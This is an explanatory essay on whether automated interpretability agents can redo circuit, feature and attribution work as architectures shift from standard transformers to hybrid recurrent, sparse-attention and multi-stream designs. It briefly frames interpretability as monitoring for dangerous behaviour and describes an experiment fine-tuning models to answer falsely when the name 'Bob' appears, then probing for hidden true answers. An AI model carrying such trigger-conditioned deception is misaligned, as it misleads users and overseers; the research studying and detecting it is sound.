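# Automated Interpretability Agents as a Hedge Against New Model Architectures

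## What interpretability results are and why a new architecture may undo them

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Developers design a language model's training, but the training produces the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and nobody writes down what those numbers do, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares this work to reverse engineering an engine. Researchers divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Sharkey and colleagues hope this will help people, among other things, monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and predict how a model will act in untested situations.

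Most interpretability results on language models come from one architecture, the standard transformer. An architecture is the plan of a network, fixed before training, that specifies which operations the network contains and how they are connected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open problem whether the field's concepts, tools and findings are specific to transformers or apply to neural computation in general. If they are specific, a new design could make years of work obsolete. AI agents might be able to redo the work for each new design so easily that the loss would hardly matter. Automation would then act as a hedge, like a financial holding that pays out when another loses value.

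### The standard transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A standard transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has 12 layers.

Each layer has two blocks. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several heads that run in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 small). For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and every token before it, then gathers information from them in proportion to the weights. A function called softmax makes the weights positive and ensures they add up to one. The second block, called the feed-forward block or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately.

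Neither block overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that at any depth:

vector after layer L = starting vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every block reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer a matrix called the unembedding turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. (The equation, like most accounts, leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split a predicted token's score into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) treats this additivity as critical to this style of analysis.

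### The basic concepts, on one sentence

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the sentence's indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 100,000 such sentences, found that it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and set out to explain how.

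Their explanation is a circuit, the subset of a model's components and the connections between them that carries out one behaviour. It has 26 attention heads. Some of them, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. At the last word, others use that signal to turn attention away from John. The "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output. The three main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The numbers give the layer and the head within it, both counted from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

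The main instrument for finding such heads is activation patching: replacing an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run, to see whether the output changes. With M standing for some measure of success, here the lead of "Mary" over "John":

effect of a component = M(normal run) − M(run with that component patched)

In the example, researchers run the model on the sentence about Mary and John but replace one head's output with its output on a version with three unrelated names. If Mary's lead shrinks, the head was carrying information the task needs. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which replaces the output only along chosen connections and so separates a head's direct influence from its influence through other heads.

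Patching shows which components matter but not what each one does, and it can mislead even about which ones matter. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, backup heads that normally do little took over the copying. The finished circuit failed their most demanding tests of completeness.

A quicker technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if it were the last. At the final "to", it shows the layer where "Mary" starts to score higher than "John". The information it decodes from a layer may not be what later layers use.

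Heads and MLPs are large units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so much research looks for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for something a person can name. In the example, one might be "this name has already appeared". The usual way to find features is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It would turn the hundreds of numbers at the final "to" into a short list of active features for someone to label. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to compare the prompts GPT-2 small gets right on this task with those it gets wrong.

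An interpretability agent is a language model with tools that forms hypotheses about another model's internals, tests them with experiments and revises them. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built one such agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). When it examined a head from the Mary and John circuit, it wrote the new prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether the head responded only to acts of giving.

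### Tools, methods and findings

"Interpretability results" covers several kinds of thing, and a new architecture does not damage them equally.

Tools are code that reads and changes activations, so a broken tool is a programming problem. The agent of Haklay and colleagues uses TransformerLens, a software library for examining transformers, and one of its functions returns the attention weights of a chosen head. If a new model replaces that attention layer with a recurrent one, the function has nothing to return. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, and updates it at every token without computing a table of weights over earlier tokens. Other functions may fail only because the new model's parts have unfamiliar names. An adapter, code that maps one architecture's modules onto the names a library uses, fixes this.

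Interpretability methods vary in how much they assume about a network's architecture. Patching needs two runs and a part whose output one can swap between them, so in principle it applies to any network, provided somebody decides what counts as a part. That decision is awkward even in a transformer because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, networks do not divide naturally along the lines of their architectural components. The logit lens assumes more, since it needs a stream of activations that the final matrix can read at any depth.

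Findings are statements about what a model does inside, such as "head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies the right name". They are the results most likely to be undone by a new architecture, and they can fail to transfer even between standard transformers. Pythia-160M is also a small standard transformer, but its circuit for the same task, one of six circuits that Haklay and colleagues collected from earlier work, uses a different set of heads. Knowing a head's location in GPT-2 small therefore doesn't help locate its counterpart in Pythia-160M.

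A coarser statement might carry over, for instance that the model discards the repeated name and outputs the other. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which different models arrive at the same algorithms in different internal forms, from strong universality, in which the internal forms also converge. They judge the weak version better supported. If they are right, changing the architecture invalidates the most specific parts of a finding first. The recorded location no longer applies, and neither does the label "name mover head" if the new model has no heads. The algorithm may still be there in some other part of the network, but someone would have to find it again. From here on, "rebuild" means redoing the tools, features, circuits and checks that existed for the old architecture.

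### How automation grew

Wang and colleagues did their analysis by hand, for a single behaviour in a small model. Labelling was the first part of such work that language models did on a large scale. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht describe the method in *Automated Interpretability* (2024). An "explainer" model received stretches of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and produced a short phrase describing what the neuron fires on. Another model then predicted activations from the phrase alone, and the phrase was scored by how well the predictions matched the real activations. The explainer saw the evidence only once and had no way to get more. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*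 (2023) found high error rates in these labels, even among those with the highest confidence, and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the labels gave them.

Circuit search became automatic at about the same time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine researchers commonly followed: choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide what units to divide the model into, then patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on each connection with its value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold.

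One test used the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which people had already found by hand. It was sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts and failed in some settings. People still had to choose the behaviour and the units, and explain what the remaining parts do.

Since 2024, agents have also begun to take over the work of explanation. MAIA, introduced that year by Rott Shaham and colleagues, designs and runs its own experiments on a unit before describing it. An agent from Haklay and colleagues does the same for the components of a circuit that people have already located. In each round, it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses to explain them, and specifies the next experiments, writing new prompts if needed. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per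 component, but a one-shot labeller given a fixed set of results did about as well.

Other work from 2026 gives agents broader tasks. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that directs one subagent to extract SAE features and another to explain them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 84 circuits. For each circuit, an agent must describe every component and work out the task the whole circuit performs. The circuits average about two components each.

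Much of this automation also depends on the standard transformer. ACDC searches a graph that a person has defined, and in a transformer that graph usually includes direct connections between distant layers because the residual stream is additive. Haklay and colleagues' agent has four tools, one of which reads attention patterns. A person or another agent has to rebuild part of such a system before it can work on an unfamiliar architecture.

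### The argument for a hedge

The case for treating automation as insurance has four premises and a conclusion. The premises are all empirical, and each could turn out false.

1. Findings do not survive a change of architecture. If many of them do survive, at least as algorithms, there is less to insure. If they fail to survive even the step from one model to the next, as head addresses do, the work needs redoing far more often than architectures change.

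2. Architectures change. This would fail if developers kept to the standard transformer, or altered only parts on which no important finding depends.

3. Agents can redo the findings. Most of the evidence comes from models and circuits that people had already studied, and Haklay and colleagues saw signs that their agent's underlying model had memorised at least one of the published answers. On a new architecture there is no published answer to remember.

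4. Redoing them will be cheap, fast and reliable enough. Each of those words needs its own yardstick: the budget, the time before the design changes again, and the use to which someone will put the results. Cost can already bite at the level of single features. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for an SAE dictionary with thousands of entries and affordable only after some selection has cut the list to a handful. As for reliability, Barez and colleagues warn that when one model writes all the explanations, its systematic errors spread to every feature it analyses.

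5. Therefore the risk of an architecture change is no strong reason against studying today's architecture.

The conclusion is a judgement about where to put effort, and no experiment settles it directly. It responds only to the worry that the architecture may change, not to doubts that the findings are useful even on current models. It may also hold only in part. If agents can relabel features cheaply but still need experts to locate circuits, they are a hedge against losing the labels but not the circuits.

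## How current frontier models depart from the standard transformer

The premise that architectures change is the easiest of the four to check, because some developers publish their models' designs along with the weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that was then the largest with downloadable weights. Only 24 of its 93 layers use softmax attention. The other 69 use a recurrent mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) to move information between tokens. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro, released in November, kept the KDA layers but used a different kind of attention in the other 24.

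Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 follow a similar plan but use different recurrent layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) calls such models hybrids because they keep a few softmax attention layers among many recurrent ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 instead uses compressed attention in almost every layer and a widened residual stream.

| Model | Layers | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
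|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 69 KDA | 24 gated MLA (softmax attention with compressed storage) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 | 69 KDA | 24 gated sparse attention |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 softmax |
| Granite 4.0-H, 1B and 7B | 40 | 36 Mamba-2 | 4 softmax |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | none | 61 compressed attention |

The evidence that architectures are changing comes from open-weight models, and the most capable models may look quite different. In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) ranks K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Closed laboratories disclose little about their architectures, so outsiders can only guess how far the evidence applies to their models. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes Claude and ChatGPT as transformer-based, but the term can also cover modified designs. DeepSeek still describes V4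 as a transformer after changing both its attention and its residual path.

### Why softmax attention is giving way

Softmax attention has to store data for every token it has read. *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough by the developers of SGLang, a program for running large models, estimates that a single million-token request would take up about 105 GB on one graphics processor if all 93 layers of K3 used MLA, its form of softmax attention. Only 24 layers use it, which reduces the total to about 27 GB. The recurrent layers add only 54 MB, however long the text.

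Dropping softmax entirely makes a model worse at recalling details from earlier in the text. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with different mixtures of softmax and linear-attention layers. General language performance hardly depended on the mixture, but recall was better in models with more softmax layers. They recommend between three and six linear-attention layers per softmax layer.

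Developers of hybrid models also swap parts for modest gains. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in trials lowered the training loss by about 0.02 and raised several benchmark scores by a few points, which was enough for the developers to adopt KDA. An interpretability tool written for one recurrent layer may therefore need changes even when the next model is also a hybrid.

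### What a token contributes

In softmax attention, a head's output for the token at position t is

oₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value vector the head computes at position j, and aₜⱼ is the attention weight, which depends on how well the query vector at t matches the key vector at j. Each position has its own term, so a researcher can read off position j's contribution as aₜⱼ vⱼ. By the later layers, position j also carries information from other tokens, so this is not quite the contribution of the word at j. The name movers in GPT-2 small were recognisable partly by the large weight they put on "Mary".

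In a linear-attention layer, the recurrent state is a single matrix S, into which the layer writes every token. In Gated DeltaNet, Wang, Zhu and colleagues give the update and the output as

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The bracketed part of the update erases what the state holds under the key kₜ, and the last term then stores the content vₜ under that key. The number βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the layer erases and writes, and αₜ shrinks the entire old state.

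Suppose two tokens have the same key k, of length one. Start with an empty state and set α = β = 1. Then

S₁ = v₁kᵀ

S₂ = v₁kᵀ(I − kkᵀ) + v₂kᵀ = v₁kᵀ − v₁kᵀ + v₂kᵀ = v₂kᵀ

After the first token, the query k returns v₁. After the second it returns v₂, and no later query can retrieve v₁ from this layer. Softmax attention would weight the two tokens equally and return the average of v₁ and v₂, keeping both in storage. Erasure is useful to the model when a later part of a text updates an earlier one. In SGLang's example, a man is in Beijing at first and later moves to Shanghai. A layer that only added new values, without erasing old ones, would return a blend of the two cities.

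For interpretability, this means that a token's contribution depends on what came after it. Softmax weights also shrink as tokens are added, since they must sum to one, but for a given query a new token scales down all the older weights by the same factor. In Gated DeltaNet, a new token can erase one earlier token's contribution and leave its neighbour's unchanged. If the keys partly overlap, the erasure is partial. For example, if the two keys in the example were 60 degrees apart, a query for the first would return 0.75 v₁ + 0.5 v₂.

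This doesn't make attribution impossible. SGLang expands the KDA update into a sum over past tokens, and the same can be done for Gated DeltaNet. The output is again Σⱼ cₜⱼ vⱼ, with

cₜⱼ = βⱼ kⱼᵀ Mⱼ₊₁ Mⱼ₊₂ … Mₜ qₜ, where Mᵤ = αᵤ(I − βᵤ kᵤ kᵤᵀ)

A researcher who records the keys, queries and gates during a run can compute every cₜⱼ and draw a table much like an attention pattern. The table needs more careful reading, though, because its entries can be negative and need not add up to one. Each entry also contains a factor M for every token after j up to t, so swapping one word in the middle of a prompt changes the entries for all the words before it. That complicates patching experiments, which usually compare two prompts that differ by a word or two.

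How bad this is depends on the recurrent layer. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) compares the main update rules. Mamba-2, the layer in Granite 4.0, has the decay α but not the erasing bracket, so later tokens fade all earlier ones equally and its table behaves more like softmax attention. KDA has the bracket and a separate decay for each channel of the key (128 per head in K3), so two tokens stored under different keys can fade at different speeds.

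K3 also omits the explicit position signals that most transformers use. According to SGLang, information about word order comes from the recurrent layers, where the contributions of older tokens have decayed more. An equivalent of a head that attends to the previous token would probably have to depend on those layers.

### Sparse and compressed attention

The remaining attention layers are changing too. In K3, the 24 MLA layers attend over the whole preceding text, so their weights can be interpreted as in GPT-2. In K3.1 Pro, Raschka explains, each layer attends only to up to 2,048 positions selected by a separate learned component called an indexer. A weight of zero can now mean either that the head scored a token as irrelevant or that the indexer excluded it beforehand. Short prompts like the one about Mary and John fit within the limit, so experiments on them might never reveal the difference.

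DeepSeek-V4 merges tokens before attending to them. After the first two layers, it alternates between two attention schemes. One stores a single compressed entry for every 4 tokens and attends only to the most relevant ones, up to 1,024 in the Pro version. The other stores one entry for every 128 tokens and attends to every entry. Both also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Outside that window, an attention weight applies to a group of tokens, so finding out which token mattered takes a further experiment.

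The change to feed-forward blocks affects attribution less. In all but the first layer of K3, a router picks 16 of 896 small networks, called experts, for each token, and two more run every time. Their combined output is still one vector, which a researcher can treat like the output of an MLP. But patching something earlier in the network may change which experts the router picks, so some neurons used in the original run have no active counterpart in the patched run, and vice versa.

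### The residual stream as a plain sum

Direct attribution and the logit lens both rely on the residual stream being a plain sum. Direct attribution splits a token's score into the contributions of individual components. The logit lens stops the sum early, on the assumption that a partial sum is the same kind of vector as the full one.

*Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plain sum has a drawback for training, because the stream grows with depth and this dilutes each layer's share. Developers have adopted two remedies, both of which change the sum.

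DeepSeek-V4 uses hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several, four in this case. With the streams stacked as the rows of a matrix X, the update is

Xₗ₊₁ = Bₗ Xₗ + Cₗ Fₗ(Aₗ Xₗ)

Aₗ combines the four streams into the single vector that layer l takes as input. Cₗ distributes the layer's output F over the streams, and Bₗ mixes the streams with one another. The model recomputes all three from the streams' current contents, so they vary with the prompt.

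The final state is still a sum over layers, but each layer's output in that sum is multiplied by the B matrices of all the layers above it. A layer's contribution therefore depends on later layers, which is the same problem that recurrent states have across time steps.

Fortunately, DeepSeek restricts B for the sake of stable training. Its entries cannot be negative, and every row and column adds up to one. Mixing of that kind moves content between streams without changing their total. (This is approximate, because the procedure that enforces the rule stops after 20 rounds.) Adding up the four streams therefore removes B from the equation:

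total after layer l = total before + cₗ Fₗ(Aₗ Xₗ)

where cₗ is the sum of the four numbers in Cₗ. The total behaves like an ordinary residual stream in which each layer's output has its own scaling factor, and direct attribution could be rebuilt on it. It would be exact only if the model's output step weighted the streams equally. A logit lens on the total is harder to justify, because each layer works on its own blend of the streams and may never use the total.

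K3 uses the other remedy, attention residuals. There is no running sum across the whole network. Instead, each layer's input is a weighted mixture of what earlier layers produced, which *Depth Memory* (2026) writes out in full. In simplified notation:

input to layer l = Σᵢ wₗᵢ δᵢ

δ₀ is the embedding and each later δᵢ is the output of layer i. The weights come from a softmax. They depend on a query vector that each layer learns in training and on the earlier outputs themselves, so they also change with the text. Storing every output would take too much memory, and K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, seven of 12 layers and one of nine. A layer chooses among the embedding, the summed output of each finished block and the partial sum of its own block.

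In a standard transformer, a head's output enters every later layer with a weight of one. In K3, the block containing that head might enter one layer with a weight of 0.6 and the next with 0.05, so the head's contribution to the stream no longer has a single value. SGLang compares the standard stream to a draft that every layer edits. K3 has no such shared stream, so the logit lens, which decodes the stream at intermediate layers, has nothing to read.

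The weights wₗᵢ partly compensate for this by showing which earlier blocks each layer draws on, information that a standard transformer doesn't provide. Within a block, the outputs still add up as they do in a standard transformer.

Both remedies seem likely to stay. Raschka reports that attention residuals add about 4% overhead in training and 2% in inference, for a small but consistent improvement. GLM-5.3-Flash, another model Raschka covers, combines KDA with four hyper-connected streams. DeepSeek's next release, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), also keeps a version of hyper-connections, but it introduces a new sparse attention scheme and splits the 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder.

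### An experiment on four streams

Researchers have started to test what the separate streams do. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream. They found no trained model with DeepSeek's kind of hyper-connections available to study, so they trained one with 781 million parameters and four streams.

In the middle layers, the four streams fell into two groups, each with similar activations, and towards the end all four converged. If similar activations meant the same function, a researcher could study one stream from each group and ignore the other.

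The main experiment tested that idea. Peng and colleagues ran the model normally and saved its activations and mixing matrices. They then set two streams at one layer to zero and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Finally they restored one of the two streams and calculated

recovery = 1 − (divergence with one stream restored) / (divergence with both at zero)

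A recovery of 100% would mean that the restored stream was enough by itself. Averaged over the layers, restoring stream 0 recovered 80.61% and restoring stream 2 recovered 74.78%. Peng and colleagues call this pair redundant. Streams 1 and 3 were less evenly matched despite their similar activations, with stream 3 recovering 82.42% and stream 1 only 66.56%. They conclude that similarity between streams is a poor predictor of whether one can replace another.

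Their table also supports the simpler reading that one stream matters less than the rest, which would explain much of the asymmetry. Stream 1 was the weaker partner in all three of its pairings, and its gap with stream 0 was larger still, 84.40% against 58.69%. Streams 2 and 3 were almost equal, at 72.80% and 71.51%.

The experiments cover a single small, weak model. It passed the knowledge check on 65 of 21,919 prompts testing factual knowledge, so the experiments track shifts in probability instead of right answers. Freezing the mixing matrices also leaves out part of what a stream does, since its contents normally help set the mixing. The experiments show which streams matter, but not what any of them represents.

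Patching and ablation worked once people had settled on "one stream at one layer" as the unit, which is encouraging for a rebuild. However, this unit gives four times as many places to intervene as a single stream would, and the similarity measure did not reliably narrow them down.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some designs are further from the transformer than any of these. BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway, solves visual puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the model must apply it to a new grid. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe two stages. The example grids update a recurrent memory S. The model then works on the new grid by applying the same function over and over to an internal workspace H:

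Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

BDH-CQ turns only the last H into an answer and doesn't write out its intermediate steps as text. Today's reasoning models do, and people can read that text even if it is an imperfect record of the computation. Researchers reporting a finding about BDH-CQ would also need to specify the step as well as the component, because the same components run at every step and may do different things at step 3 and step 30.

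Patching could in principle work on H, but outsiders cannot try it. Pathway keeps the dimensions and exact update rules secret, and the evaluators who reproduced its score had no access to the weights.

BDH-CQ has 150 million parameters, about one for every 19,000 in Kimi K3. It solved 118 of the 400 puzzles in the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, or 29.5%, within two attempts each. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, on its low setting, reached 34.2%. BDH-CQ is cheaper, at $0.0007 per puzzle, about an eleventh of what Luna costs after a price cut in July 2026. BDH-CQ was trained only on puzzles of this kind. According to Live Science, Pathway plans to scale the design up to 600 billion parameters and build a language model on it.

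## Which methods and findings carry over to other architectures

Most tests of whether interpretability results carry over to other architectures have used small recurrent models and, since 2026, hybrid models. Some of the field's basic ideas have already carried over once. Barez and colleagues point out that circuit research began with convolutional networks for images before researchers applied it to transformers.

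### What counts as the same finding

To judge whether a finding carries over, we need a standard for when two mechanisms count as the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which components of two models can correspond. They may do the same job (functional), appear at the same stage of training (developmental), sit at a similar depth (positional), connect to other components in the same way (relational), or occupy the same region of weight space (configurational). Only functional correspondence is strictly necessary. Trott argues that this vocabulary would stay useful even if automated tools could analyse every new model from scratch.

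Specific positions such as "head 9.9" are unlikely to transfer. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a name mover head in the same position even in a retrained GPT-2 small.

Trott tested the easiest case, in which the architecture and data stay the same and only the random seed changes. The seed determines a model's starting weights. The test covered nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score was

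R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i−1), for i from 2 to n

where A(i, i−1) is the attention weight that token i gives to the token before it. In every size, high-scoring heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of about 300 billion training tokens. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment doesn't establish that they do the same job for each model.

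Retraining the old model would also lose some findings, so a fair assessment of a new architecture compares the new model with a retrained copy of the old one.

### Methods on purely recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024, later published at AAAI in 2025), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose applied three methods developed on transformers to recurrent neural networks (RNNs). They studied two families, Mamba and RWKV, neither of which uses softmax attention. They left out StripedHyena because it contains some attention layers, so their results don't cover hybrids.

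One of the methods was steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To get the vector, they used pairs of prompts that answer the same multiple-choice question in opposite ways, one showing the behaviour and the other not. Then, at a given layer,

steering vector = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

They did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and multiplied the vectors by factors usually between −3 and 3. The method needed no changes, but its effects were somewhat smaller than in transformers. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, compared with 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text. Steering hardly changed sycophancy in either model. The 7-billion-parameter RWKV also responded less than Llama 2 for some behaviours,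 though more consistently.

An RNN can also be steered through its recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the state and found that the resulting vector could steer both models by itself. Combining it with the ordinary steering vector slightly increased the effect, but the total was less than the sum of the two separate effects. They suggest this is because ordinary steering already changes the state indirectly.

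State steering also has a practical advantage: its vector can be added just once, right before the reply, because the state carries it forward. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token while the model writes. In one example, the vector was the state for "Use French" minus the state for "Write in English". With this vector added, RWKV was asked for a story about dogs and wrote it in French.

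Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, adapted steering further for state-space models, the class of recurrent models that includes Mamba. These models have no attention heads, so the team had to define new units. They chose directions in the recurrent block whose activations varied most across texts, kept those whose removal hurt the model's predictions, and multiplied them by 2 or 5. Scores rose by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

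The tuned lens, the next method that Paulo and colleagues tried, is a refinement of the logit lens. Instead of applying the unembedding directly to the residual stream h, it adjusts h first:

prediction = unembed(A h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, which researchers train to bring the decoded prediction close to the model's final one. Paulo and colleagues trained lenses for three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV. As in transformers, the tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. The logit lens did badly in Mamba's early layers. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so decoding an early layer mostly returns the input.

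Paulo and colleagues explain that the tuned lens transfers because it only requires layers that add their output to a running stream, which both RNNs have. Replacing attention with recurrence leaves that stream in place. Kimi K3's attention residuals and DeepSeek-V4's four streams change it, so success on Mamba is little evidence that a lens would work on either model.

The last method was probing for knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to give false answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and true ones when it contained "Alice", with a separate version of each model for each of eleven tasks. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on easy "Alice" questions. They tested whether these probes could still identify the true answers to hard "Bob" questions, where the model's own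 answers were false.

The scores are AUROCs, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, and a simpler probe based on differences of means scored 0.78 and 0.75. On two of the arithmetic tasks, the probes scored close to 0.5 in both models. A related detector, meant to flag when the model was answering as it does for Bob, worked slightly less well on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

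All three methods treat a layer's activations as one vector and don't require a description of the layer's components, which probably explains why they transferred so easily. Paulo and colleagues did not test any circuit methods.

### Features

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared the features of Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both models learned from the same dataset and split text into the same tokens. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of each model, ran both models on the same million tokens, and recorded how strongly each feature fired on each token. They then looked for the best Mamba match for every Pythia feature:

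similarity of Pythia feature i = maximum over all Mamba features j of corr(vᵢ, wⱼ)

Here vᵢ and wⱼ are the two features' activations over the million tokens, and corr is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. Picking the maximum from hundreds of thousands of candidates inflates the score, so the comparisons are needed to interpret it.

| Pythia-160M's features compared with | Average similarity |
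|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same model | 0.806 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Random features | below 0.2 |

Retraining Pythia, a transformer, lowered the average match score between features by 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowered it by only another 0.044. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the match in the retrained Pythia. More than 55% had a match above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Individual neurons matched much less well, with fewer than 15% scoring above 0.4.

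Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth. For example, a feature for the phrase "more or less" appeared in layer 6 of Pythia and layer 12 of Mamba, with a correlation of 0.83.

The closest matches are mostly simple features that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features with the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers their correlation, so a middling score might indicate a real counterpart or only a loose resemblance. For this reason, Wang, Ge and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. The evidence that features carry over is therefore weakest for abstract features, which an audit for deception would need.

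The pattern held at 2.8 billion parameters, where the average was 0.792 for Mamba and 0.847 for a second Pythia. RWKV was less similar, so a single transfer rate can't describe all recurrent models. Pythia's features averaged 0.61 when matched to those of a small RWKV, and RWKV's averaged 0.49 when matched to Pythia's.

In a later paper, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) classify 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features as aligned with a feature in Pythia-70M. They measure alignment by dividing the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does. The best matches all scored between 0.234 and 0.411, and they set the threshold for "aligned" at 0.35 after seeing that range. Even the best pair therefore fired together on only about two in five of the tokens where either fired.

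Whether 0.35 is high depends on how often the features fire. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance, while two that each fire on 1% would score about 0.005. Nagaraj and colleagues leave a random baseline to future work, and without one we can conclude little from the 99.98% figure.

Models with similar features may still use them differently. Mohan and colleagues disturbed the directions they had selected in Mamba and tested it on fill-in-the-blank questions about nine kinds of fact. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose for all nine and more than doubled for seven. In a comparable test on a transformer, perplexity fell for seven of the nine. They conclude that Mamba stores facts in relatively few, overlapping directions. However, their procedure selects 668 of 768 directions in Mamba, so the test may have disrupted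 most of a layer.

### The induction circuit

Wang, Ge and colleagues also looked for a known circuit, the induction circuit, in Mamba. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated pattern. For example, if "Priya Nair" has appeared once, the model predicts "Nair" after the next "Priya". In transformers, two attention heads account for most of this ability. A previous-token head records, at the position of "Nair", that "Priya" came before it. At the second "Priya", an induction head attends to the position with that record and copies its token.

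Mamba has no attention heads to patch, so Wang, Ge and colleagues patched its recurrent states. They gave the model random sequences of the form A B … A and replaced a layer's state just before the second A with the state from a run containing a different B. Doing this in layer 17 lowered the correct token's score by 8 to 10 points, while the next largest effects were about 2 points.

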